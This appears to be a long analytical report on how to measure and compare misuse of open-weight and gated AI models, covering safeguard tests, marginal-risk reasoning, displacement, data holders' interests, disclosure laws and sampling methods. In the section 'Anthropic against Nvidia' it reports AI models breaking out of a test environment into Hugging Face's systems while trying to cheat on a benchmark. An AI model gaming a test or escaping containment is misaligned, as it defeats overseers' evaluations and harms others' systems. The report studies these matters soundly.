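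The share who get help isn't quite the compliance rate either, because people can try again. Suppose a model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone with a private copy who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting help at least once. Now suppose a gated model complies just as often, but its operator closes the account after one in five refusals. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *k* the chance of a ban after a refusal, the chance of ever succeeding is:

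*p* ÷ (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

With these figures it is 21 percent, no matter how many times the person is willing to try. Two models with identical compliance rates can therefore give misusers very different chances of success. A test that sends each prompt only once does not measure the effect of bans. Bans help less if banned users can easily open new accounts, as the resellers of Claude do. Both calculations also overstate how much repeated attempts help if a model that refuses a request once nearly always refuses it again.

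Hacking output is the easiest to check, because an exploit either runs or doesn't. For weapons, testers have to rely on expert judgment. In the terrorism pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate content that somebody could act on. These are serious findings, but the number of models that fail "at least once" grows with the length of the test. A model that fails on 1 percent of prompts has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in ten prompts and a 63 percent chance in 100.

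A laboratory can't reproduce the final step. A person with working instructions may lose interest, lack materials or get caught. A hacker may meet defenders who weren't in AISI's simulated networks. Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of real plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help. The record has more than 30 cases, linked to over 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. To connect it to its own test, the organization would need to know how many people had asked for such help. Similarly, the lack of known attacks in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release doesn't refute Anthropic's test, because the test didn't measure how many attackers there were or how many of them investigators would trace.

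### Early warning from interested testers

The best reason to run safeguard tests is that they can be done before any harm occurs. An incident database can record an attack only after it happens, and by then the weights of an open model may be on thousands of computers. Two developers have made release decisions that a count of past misuse could not have prompted. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it finished its security assessments, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do. Fasano and colleagues credit the trusted defenders who got early access to Mythos Preview with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

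Tests are also easier to repeat than a company's search of its own logs, if the testers share enough detail with people who can be trusted with it. But test results go out of date. Developers can train a model on well-known test questions without making it safer in general, and attackers can find a technique the testers never tried. A provider can also tighten or loosen its filters after a test. An open model's released weights don't change, although people keep producing altered versions.

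Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its researchers chose which attacks to use on both companies' models. Even a fair choice could have favored Claude, because a company has probably defended its own models against the techniques its staff know. Organizations with no rival model to sell support the researchers' conclusion about GLM-5.3's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

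The comparison of safeguards depends much more on Anthropic's own choices. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 already helped with exploits, which makes the high figure for GLM-5.3 believable. The zero for Claude most needs an outside test, using attacks that Anthropic hasn't seen.

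## Would the same misuse have happened through another channel?

Even if researchers knew the true misuse rate of every channel, they couldn't tell how much harm each channel causes, because people choose which one to use. Testers can send the same requests to every model, but criminals aren't randomly assigned to models.

### How misusers choose a channel

Monitoring drives some people away from gated services. The dark-web forum members who warned one another against cloud tools would probably have tried to make abuse images with any tool that felt safe. Their presence raises the misuse rate of open-weight models, but it doesn't show that those models led them to offend.

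Other people accept the risk of being caught because they want the strongest model, or because they can't run a large one themselves. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used gated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A teenager who wants to undress a classmate in a photo will probably use whichever app comes up first.

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on gated models, because dedicated teams will monitor and block them. Saxe adds that attackers can make open-weight models more useful than gated ones by removing the safety training and training them further for attacks.

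Many of the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans may have nothing to do with hacking, so they are weak evidence against Saxe. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of hackers are better evidence, because they show that hundreds of attackers used Claude. But ban counts leave out attackers who avoided gated models. If 10,000 attackers use AI, 9,000 of them avoid gated models and providers catch half of the rest, providers will report 500 banned attackers and Saxe will still be right. Operations that combine several models also show that an attacker can use a gated model for some steps without relying on it.

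Saxe's argument weakens part of his case that "the sky is not falling". He bases that claim partly on threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which suggest that AI has mostly improved existing tactics. If most serious attackers avoid those companies' models, the reports are weak evidence about what serious attackers do. He also cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which presumably has other sources.

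### When one channel closes

Misusers who lose one channel may move to another, which criminologists call displacement. In an invented example, AI misuse causes 1,000 harmful cases a year, 600 through open-weight models and 400 through a gated service. Each misuser causes one case. If the open-weight channel closes, 80 percent of its misusers move to the gated service, whose safeguards stop a quarter of those who move. If the gated service closes instead, 75 percent of its misusers move to open-weight models, where nothing stops them.

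| Invented figures | Open-weight channel closes | Gated service closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the closed channel | 600 | 400 |
| Misusers who move | 480 | 300 |
| Movers who still cause harm | 360 | 300 |
| Cases prevented | 240 | 100 |
| Fall in total cases | 24% | 10% |

Open-weight models account for 60 percent of the cases, but closing that channel prevents only 24 percent. In general:

cases prevented = cases in the closed channel × (1 − share who move × share of movers who succeed)

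The harm per case can change too. If the gated model is more capable and doubles the damage that each mover does, the 360 remaining cases cause as much harm as 720 cases did before the closure.

The public record could be badly misleading about how closing either channel affects total harm. Suppose that 20 percent of gated cases and 1 percent of open-weight cases become public. Before any closure, the record contains 86 cases. Closing the open-weight channel raises that to 152, because the people who switched now use a monitored service, even though total harm has fallen by a quarter. Closing the gated service cuts the record to nine cases, while 900 people are still causing harm.

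### The marginal-risk framework

The usual way to analyze this problem comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework estimates marginal risk, here the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add to what gated models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. It has six steps, adapted from the way computer security experts analyze threats. They worked through it for two kinds of misuse:

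| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and groups make images of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
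| 3. Describe the existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs, and defenders' own searches | Platforms can take images down, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Users can train a model on one person and share it with non-experts; many documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt | AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws | Image models run on phones, so stopping their spread is not feasible; acting against models of specific people is |
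| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Safeguards on future models won't affect those already released |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The second and third steps cover the risks and defenses that already exist, which are often overlooked. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same explanation, and a phishing email written by AI still has to get past the spam filter. In the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues also consider that providers of gated models have difficulty telling attackers from defenders.

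Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to grade seven earlier studies of open models, one each on phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images and CSAM. The analysis was incomplete in six. None of those six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. Researchers were covering different steps of the framework and making different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had been so heated.

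The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and has not held up well, because GLM-5.3 can build working exploits and attackers can download it. The rating for sexual images has held up much better. The fifth step matters there because it shows where to intervene. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, by some of the same researchers, had suggested acting against model-sharing sites rather than the underlying models. Civitai, one such site, had let users offer rewards for the best model for making pornography of a real person.

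The framework isn't a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### From the NTIA to attempts at measurement

The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, based its 2024 report to the president on the same idea. Most of the companies and campaign groups it consulted supported this approach. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with gated models of the same class. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models that people could already download.

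The last condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, since nobody can recall released weights. But it also makes each new release look less risky by comparison with earlier ones. The NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

It also found the three conditions difficult to assess. Most research covers models that have already been released, so evidence for restricting a model may arrive too late to restrict it. In the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency calls measuring marginal risk "extremely difficult" and recommends that the government monitor early warning signs. One such sign is the capabilities of the best gated models, because open models are likely to match them within months or years.

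In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected harm from nine kinds of cyberattack, first with little or no AI and then with current AI. For each kind, they multiplied their estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The expected harm was higher with current AI in seven of the nine scenarios.

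The baseline figures came from past attacks and threat intelligence, but the estimates of AI's effect are judgments. Nine security experts made them for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts made them for the others, with a human expert checking for implausible answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also compare AI with almost no AI, so their results don't show what would happen if attackers lost open models but kept gated ones.

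Progress on that narrower question has been slow. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than gated ones. Tse and colleagues, writing almost three years after Kapoor and colleagues, report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing tools. They recommend making that comparison before release, and also testing versions deliberately retrained for misuse, since attackers will have those too.

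### Many small steps

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If every new model raises the expected harm by 5 percent over what was already possible, 20 releases multiply it by more than two and a half. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

A related problem arises even without growth. Suppose two open models are equally good at writing malware, and anyone who loses access to one will switch to the other. Removing only one would prevent no harm, so each has a marginal risk of zero, but removing both would prevent a lot of harm. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the concept for this kind of reason, arguing that institutions now use it to justify unacceptable risks.

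Developers of gated models have built similar reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker protection, provided that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

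Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge when this is safe, because it may overestimate a rival's model or overlook some of that model's safeguards. One careless release could also lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it needs fewer safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

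Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the problem is the moving baseline, not the question of what a release adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they are using. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk they will tolerate, and keep to that limit. In the example of 5 percent steps, a limit of 50 percent above the original level would stop the ninth release, even though it raises expected harm by only 5 percent, as each earlier release did.

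A fixed limit is a good answer in principle, but enforcing it requires an estimate of how far the total risk has risen. People turned to marginal risk partly to avoid this, because the difference between two situations is easier to estimate than the total. A fixed limit also doesn't settle which of two interchangeable models to restrict. Deciding that requires assessing them together.

### Comparing before and after

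Past events can provide more direct evidence of cause than estimates can. Researchers could measure a harm before and after a developer releases a model, a service shuts down or a website bans a type of content. They need a measure that works equally well whatever tool people use, such as the number of phishing emails that reach a large mail provider. A service's own count of misuse cases is unsuitable because it ends when the service shuts down.

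Each event has its own weakness as evidence. Other models improve in the same months as a release, and the publicity makes investigators look harder for misuse. A short shutdown may only delay crimes, while a long one gives people time to find a substitute. Sites often impose bans when misuse is at a peak, so it might have fallen anyway.

A comparison group can help account for changes that affect both groups, but misuse that moves from one group to the other can bias the comparison. Suppose that two sites each host 1,000 abusive models. One bans them and its total falls to 400, but 500 of the removed models reappear on the other, bringing its total to 1,500. Subtracting the second site's change from the first's makes the ban appear to have removed 1,100 models, more than the first site hosted, when the total across both sites fell by only 100.

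The closest thing to a test of an open release is a comparison of two image models from 2022 in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a gated service that blocked explicit content and the names of celebrities. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of specific individuals, whereas Stable Diffusion became a leading tool for doing so. One security firm found that the number of discussion threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023.

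A count of threads isn't a count of images. Another tool, DreamBooth, also appeared in September 2022 and let people adapt a model to a particular face with three to five photos. But DreamBooth works by retraining the model, so it became popular partly because of the open release. Together with the gap between the two models, this is fairly good evidence that the release caused additional harm.

Stability AI then changed its training data, which created a second comparison. It filtered adult content out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, and apparently stopped doing so for SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the versions on Civitai that users had tagged as sexual:

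| Model | Sexual versions | Sexual versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of sexual versions fell by a factor of about 200 and then recovered. But judging by the ratios, Stable Diffusion 2 also had only about 930 other versions, compared with roughly 76,000 for its predecessor. Most of the fall therefore happened because the model was unpopular for every purpose. The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity, since users complained about it, but Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design may also have contributed. More importantly, anyone who disliked the new model could keep using the old one, so the comparison shows that filtering can make one model less useful for sexual images, but not that people made fewer of them.

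Civitai's May 2025 ban on models that recreate real people shows displacement more directly. The site imposed the ban under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. Users then organized to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai. If the ban covered a similar number, about 15 percent reappeared on Hugging Face, though users may well have saved the most popular ones first. Nobody has shown how the ban affected the number of images produced.

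Kamachee and colleagues argue that such measures can still work when determined people get around them, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They point to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. That supports the idea that inconvenience deters casual users, but the finding may not apply to professional criminals, who have more to gain from looking for another tool.

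## Who holds the data, and what are their interests?

Civitai could see how often people had downloaded the models it later banned, and Hugging Face could see how often people downloaded the copies re-uploaded to its site, but neither could see what people made with the models on their own computers. Most data on misuse are split among several holders in this way, and each holder decides, within the law, how much to release.

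| Holder | What it can see | What it publishes | What it keeps private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of gated models | Requests, answers, accounts and payments | Bans, appeals, CSAM reports, selected cases; sometimes user totals | Logs, reasons for most bans, detectors' error rates |
| Companies that host open weights | The same, for their own customers | Rarely anything about misuse | Logs, bans, each customer's usage |
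| Model-sharing sites | Uploads, downloads and some of the accounts behind them | Download counts, model descriptions, occasional figures on blocked uploads | Logs that tell one user from another |
| Routing services | The model, time and size of each request; some prompts | Shares of tokens and requests | Individual customers' records |
| App stores | Installs, revenue, complaints and the app's developer | Google shows rough installs for each app; Apple shows none | Exact installs |
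| Hotlines | Images, reports and sometimes metadata | Yearly totals, severity and trends | The images and anything that identifies a victim |
| Security firms | Customers' networks, malware, forums and exposed servers | Selected cases and headline figures | Victims' names and most raw data |
| Police | Seized devices, and companies' records if the law allows | Individual prosecutions | Evidence in open cases |

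A gated developer is best placed to publish a real misuse rate, because it knows both how much people use its service and which cases of misuse it has caught. So far, the published figures can't be combined into such a rate. Anthropic publishes its bans and government requests for data but no user total, while OpenAI publishes a user total but mostly selected cases of misuse.

The table omits developers of open-weight models because they cannot see how people use private copies. Only the police regularly look inside private computers, and they need a suspect first. If the suspect used a gated service, the police can also ask the company for its records, so even in criminal cases, evidence of misuse is easier to find for gated models.

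### What each side stands to gain

A company that sells access to a gated model may win customers, and perhaps favorable rules, if open-weight rivals look dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. But the company also loses if its own model looks popular with criminals. A high number of bans could suggest either a lot of misuse or good policing, so it isn't obvious whether Anthropic's interests favor a higher or lower number.

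Open-weight developers and the chip maker Nvidia gain from low estimates of misuse. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, explains that Nvidia could sell far more chips if many rivals to Anthropic thrive, while Anthropic has to persuade customers that its models are worth a much higher price. Nvidia may also come to control the best-known record of open-model downloads, which Hugging Face holds. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing a $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

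App stores take a commission on many sales, including those of apps that undress people, so they have a reason not to look too hard for such apps. Hotlines depend on public concern for their funding. Security firms sell protection, so a high estimate of almost any AI threat helps them sell more. Some of them also use open models for defense. Axios reports that the security firm Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for defensive work, while also suggesting that Z.ai might have built it by illegally copying the abilities of American models.

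Many companies have interests in both open and gated models. OpenAI sells gated models and also releases open weights. It warned policymakers about powerful open models and then signed an industry letter supporting open models.

A data holder's interests are a reason to check its numbers, but they don't show that the numbers are wrong. CrowdStrike published the forum count in which ChatGPT came far ahead of every other model, and later joined an Nvidia-led alliance to promote open models in security. Membership could give CrowdStrike a reason to make gated models look bad, but the count covers 2025, before the alliance existed, and CrowdStrike's own analysts played down ChatGPT's lead.

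A company can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish, even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose it runs 20 fair tests of its own model against an equally safe rival. By chance, its model does better in about ten of them. If the company publishes only those, readers will see about ten wins and no losses. They would need to know how many tests the company ran, as well as whether it ran each one properly.

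A statement is more credible when it goes against the interests of whoever makes it. Tse and colleagues, who include employees of Z.ai, acknowledge that an open-weight developer can't trace misuse after release. Because Z.ai releases open weights, this is better evidence than the same statement from Anthropic, whose models are gated.

### Anthropic against Nvidia

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited the episode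 to argue for open models when he launched Nvidia's AI security alliance on July 27. *Anthropic回应开源争议，英伟达进一步牵头成立AI联盟* (吕, 2026) quotes him as writing that closed AI had hindered the investigation and an open model had helped contain the intrusion.

This is evidence that a gated model's filters can obstruct defenders, a problem that counts of misuse leave out. A single case can't show how often this happens. The break-in itself wasn't misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but a database that sorts incidents by developer would add it to OpenAI's total.

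On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on the company's website to accusations that it wanted to ban open models to protect its business. He denied ever seeking a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argued that capable open models may pose a higher risk than closed ones because developers lose control of them. He gave no misuse figures and said that testing before release should determine whether open models are riskier.

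According to Axios, Nvidia replied that people can misuse open models but that the risks are "not unique to open systems". This would be true whether open models accounted for 1 percent of misuse or 99 percent. Amodei's argument is about what a developer can control, and it too could hold for almost any split of misuse between open and gated models.

Anthropic released more data on September 29, when Fasano and colleagues published their tests of GLM-5.3, but the tests measured safeguards rather than misuse. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, at a White House lunch that day Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest.

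People can sincerely believe a claim that also benefits them, so their honesty doesn't resolve the disagreement. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) describes a rumor in Congress that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing. Thallam thinks an engineer can earnestly believe a new model is a remarkable threat, and that nobody can prove or refute this beforehand.

Both camps could have offered more relevant data. Anthropic could publish the share of its active accounts that it bans for hacking, and how often its investigators find signs that a banned hacker also used an open model. Hugging Face, a member of Nvidia's alliance, could count the users who download models with the refusals removed. None of these figures would settle whether people misuse open or gated models more, but each would be better evidence about misuse than the July statements were.

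### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an investigation focused on where the models come from, how developers train them, whether they copied American models, and how companies acquire them. The investigation was not intended to compare misuse rates.

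In their foreword, the chairs cite two findings as evidence about misuse, both about what the model GLM-5.3 can do. The first is that it could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs attribute this finding to "an American frontier AI developer", evidently Anthropic. Without the name, readers can't see that the finding comes from a competitor, and later writers may cite it as a conclusion of Congress. The second finding is from the US government's own assessment of GLM-5.3, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

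The foreword's example of actual misuse is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is serious, but it is only one campaign, and we can't tell from the model's name alone whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or used a hosted service.

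The committees may have contributed more to the denominator. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. That is about 29 million a year from a single customer, for which Hugging Face might have recorded only a few downloads. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba may not have known about this use either. The committees concluded that much of the use of Chinese models is "hard to track", which means nobody can calculate a reliable misuse rate for them.

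*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The report also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which could help investigators attribute misuse of apps. Restrictions on honest companies can raise a model's misuse rate without any increase in misuse. For example, if a model has 1 million users, including 100 misusers, and 400,000 honest users have to stop, the rate rises from 100 to 167 per million. Amodei argued in July that banning US businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse because misusers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

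### Reasons to keep logs private

Holders also have good reasons to keep the data secret. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets, and removing names may not protect them. In 2006, AOL released search logs with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Chat logs usually contain much more detail than searches.

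Logs of misuse are also dangerous because they may include working attack code or instructions for a weapon. If a provider explains exactly what triggers its detectors, criminals can learn to avoid them. Police may ask a company to stay quiet while they investigate, and a hotline can't give abuse images to a university so that researchers can check the hotline's count.

People often choose open-weight models for privacy. Tse and colleagues list keeping sensitive data on the user's own premises among the models' benefits. When a hospital runs a model locally to protect its patients, its use is missing from the public record, just as a fraudster's is when he runs one locally to avoid the police.

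These strong arguments against publishing conversations are weak when applied to totals, such as the number of active accounts or of bans for each type of violation, because totals like these don't identify anybody. A company may still want to hide them from competitors, but regulators can weigh that commercial reason differently.

### What the law requires

| Law | Who has to disclose | Does it reach open-weight developers? | Does it yield a denominator? |
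|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: transparency reports | Services that carry, store or show users' content | Only for such services that they run | Partly: larger platforms must publish their average monthly users in the EU |
| EU Digital Services Act: researcher access | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once the European Commission designates them | Only if they run one | Possibly, on request |
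| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53: critical safety incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No |
| US law on reporting CSAM | Online services that learn of apparent CSAM | Only for services they run | No |

Anthropic's first report under the Digital Services Act shows the limits of a law written mainly for social media and marketplaces. According to Anthropic's overview, the report covers May to December 2025 and only those features of the Claude.ai chatbot that fall within the act, so it leaves out the API. Anthropic had to use the EU's standard templates, which it says don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Researchers can't combine its figures with those from a social network's report, or compare them with the use of private models, which the act doesn't cover.

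The act's provisions on researcher access may be more useful. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The European Commission has designated X and the Apple and Google app stores as such platforms, so researchers could try to obtain figures on the images Grok posts or on installs of "nudify" apps. These are two of the few areas where they could measure misuse against the right denominator.

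The AI Act and SB 53 apply to developers whether or not they release weights. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A gated developer can discover an incident in its logs, while an open-weight developer has to hear about it from somebody else, so the same duties will produce different numbers of reports from the two groups. Enforcing those duties against a developer in another country may also be difficult.

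Both laws set a high bar. The AI Act's serious incidents include deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers, among other things, harm from "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary scams would not qualify. Developers report to officials rather than to the public, and California will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares regulation in the EU, the US, China and the UK, and finds significant disparities in safety practices between countries and between developers. Thallam, responding to failures during AI testing rather than to misuse, suggests that Congress could create a national system for reporting incidents.

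US law requires online services to report CSAM to NCMEC only once they know about it, and doesn't require them to search for it. A company that scans every upload may file thousands of reports, while one that doesn't scan can lawfully file none if it never learns of any CSAM. Someone who runs a model at home isn't providing an online service, so they have no duty to report.

The most informative ratio Anthropic has released is its estimate of how much of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. The estimate appeared in its filing to go public, not in a disclosure required by any of these laws. US securities law lets investors sue over important omissions from such a filing, which gives companies a strong reason to disclose bad news. As a public company, Anthropic now has to report to investors regularly, but nothing guarantees that it will repeat the figure or that OpenAI will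 publish a comparable one.

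## What would an auditable comparison require?

A fair comparison of the misuse of open and gated models would have to combine a random sample of what people do on gated services with a sample of victims, whatever tool the offender used. Providers' logs wouldn't be enough, even with legal access to all of them, because no provider has logs of the copies of open models that people run privately. Fake sexual images of adults make a good test case, because finding them depends less on a provider's logs.

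### Fixing the question first

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for questions about AI harms: among a given group of subjects with some opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? They designed it to track one harm over time, but it also suits a comparison of channels. For example, among adults in England and Wales who used an AI image tool through a given channel, how many made a sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent between January and June 2027?

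The question settles details that other counts leave open: it covers one harm, uses people as the denominator, and applies the same period to everyone. The law in England and Wales already forbids making such images with any tool, so the definition doesn't depend on a company's terms of service. The researchers still have to decide whether an image of someone in a bikini counts as sexual, a choice that strongly affected the estimates for Grok. They also have to name the channels, and should divide "open" into at least two, downloaded weights and open weights served by a host.

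The researchers should publish their analysis plan before they see any data. Without one, four definitions of misuse, three denominators and two periods would let them make 24 comparisons and report whichever one they liked. In the plan, they should specify the main comparison, which cases to exclude, how to treat unclear ones, and when they will decline to make an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a quantity if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat that as a finding.

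### Sampling conversations on gated services

For a gated service, an auditor can estimate the base rate of misuse directly by having reviewers label a random sample of all conversations, including those the provider never flagged. This is called prevalence sampling. To measure the share of people who misuse the service, the auditor samples accounts and reviews each account's activity during the period.

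The reviewers shouldn't know which provider a conversation came from, since someone who already thinks a company is careless may count its doubtful cases as misuse. The auditor can mix conversations from several providers in one queue and remove the providers' names. Chatbots have recognizable styles, so it would also help if the auditor asked the reviewers to guess the provider and published how often they were right.

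Misuse is rare, so the sample has to be large. If *p* is the true rate, the number of conversations needed to estimate it to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, is:

sample size = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* ≈ 96 ÷ *p*

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 960,000 conversations. For the same precision, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives 95,941 items for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 9,508 for 1 in 100. Each sample contains about 96 violations, because the precision depends almost entirely on how many violations the reviewers find. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many conversations.

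Reading 960,000 conversations from one provider would take 16,000 hours at a minute each, or about nine years of one person's work. If two providers' rates each have a margin of error of 20 percent, the ratio between them has a margin of nearly 30 percent, so the study could miss a modest difference.

### Looking harder where misuse is likely

An auditor can cut the cost by sampling more heavily among conversations that a detector has flagged, then giving each sampled conversation a weight to correct for this. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations, of which 10,000 are misuse, and its detector flags a million conversations that include 80 percent of the misuse:

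| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 99 million |
| Misuse among them | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Conversations sampled | 50,000 | 225,000 |
| Number that each sampled conversation represents | 20 | 440 |
| Misuse the sample should contain | 400 | 4 or 5 |

Multiplying the misuse found in each group by that group's weight gives about 8,000 and 2,000 cases, the correct totals. The estimate is about as precise as one from 960,000 random conversations, but uses only 275,000. A poor detector makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

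Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the four or five cases in the unflagged group, since finding one more would add 440 to the total. An auditor who skipped that group because it yields so few cases would miss a fifth of the misuse here, and the loss can be worse elsewhere. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched for users' hostility toward chatbots with lists of phrases and a moderation tool. When the researchers checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged, they found four missed cases. With such a small sample, the true share of unflagged messages that are hostile could be anywhere from about 6 to 31 percent, but even 6 percent would be a lot of missed cases in a large collection.

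Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that sampling risky items more heavily found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. But in their simulation, the most extreme weighting produced a margin of error nearly three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few items with huge weights dominated the result.

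Labeling errors are a bigger threat than sampling errors when misuse is this rare. Like automated detectors, reviewers can produce as many false alarms as correct labels, and a larger sample doesn't help, because it contains proportionally more mistakes. If the auditor knows how often reviewers catch real misuse (*r*) and how often they wrongly label innocent use (*f*), a standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues describe, is:

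true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

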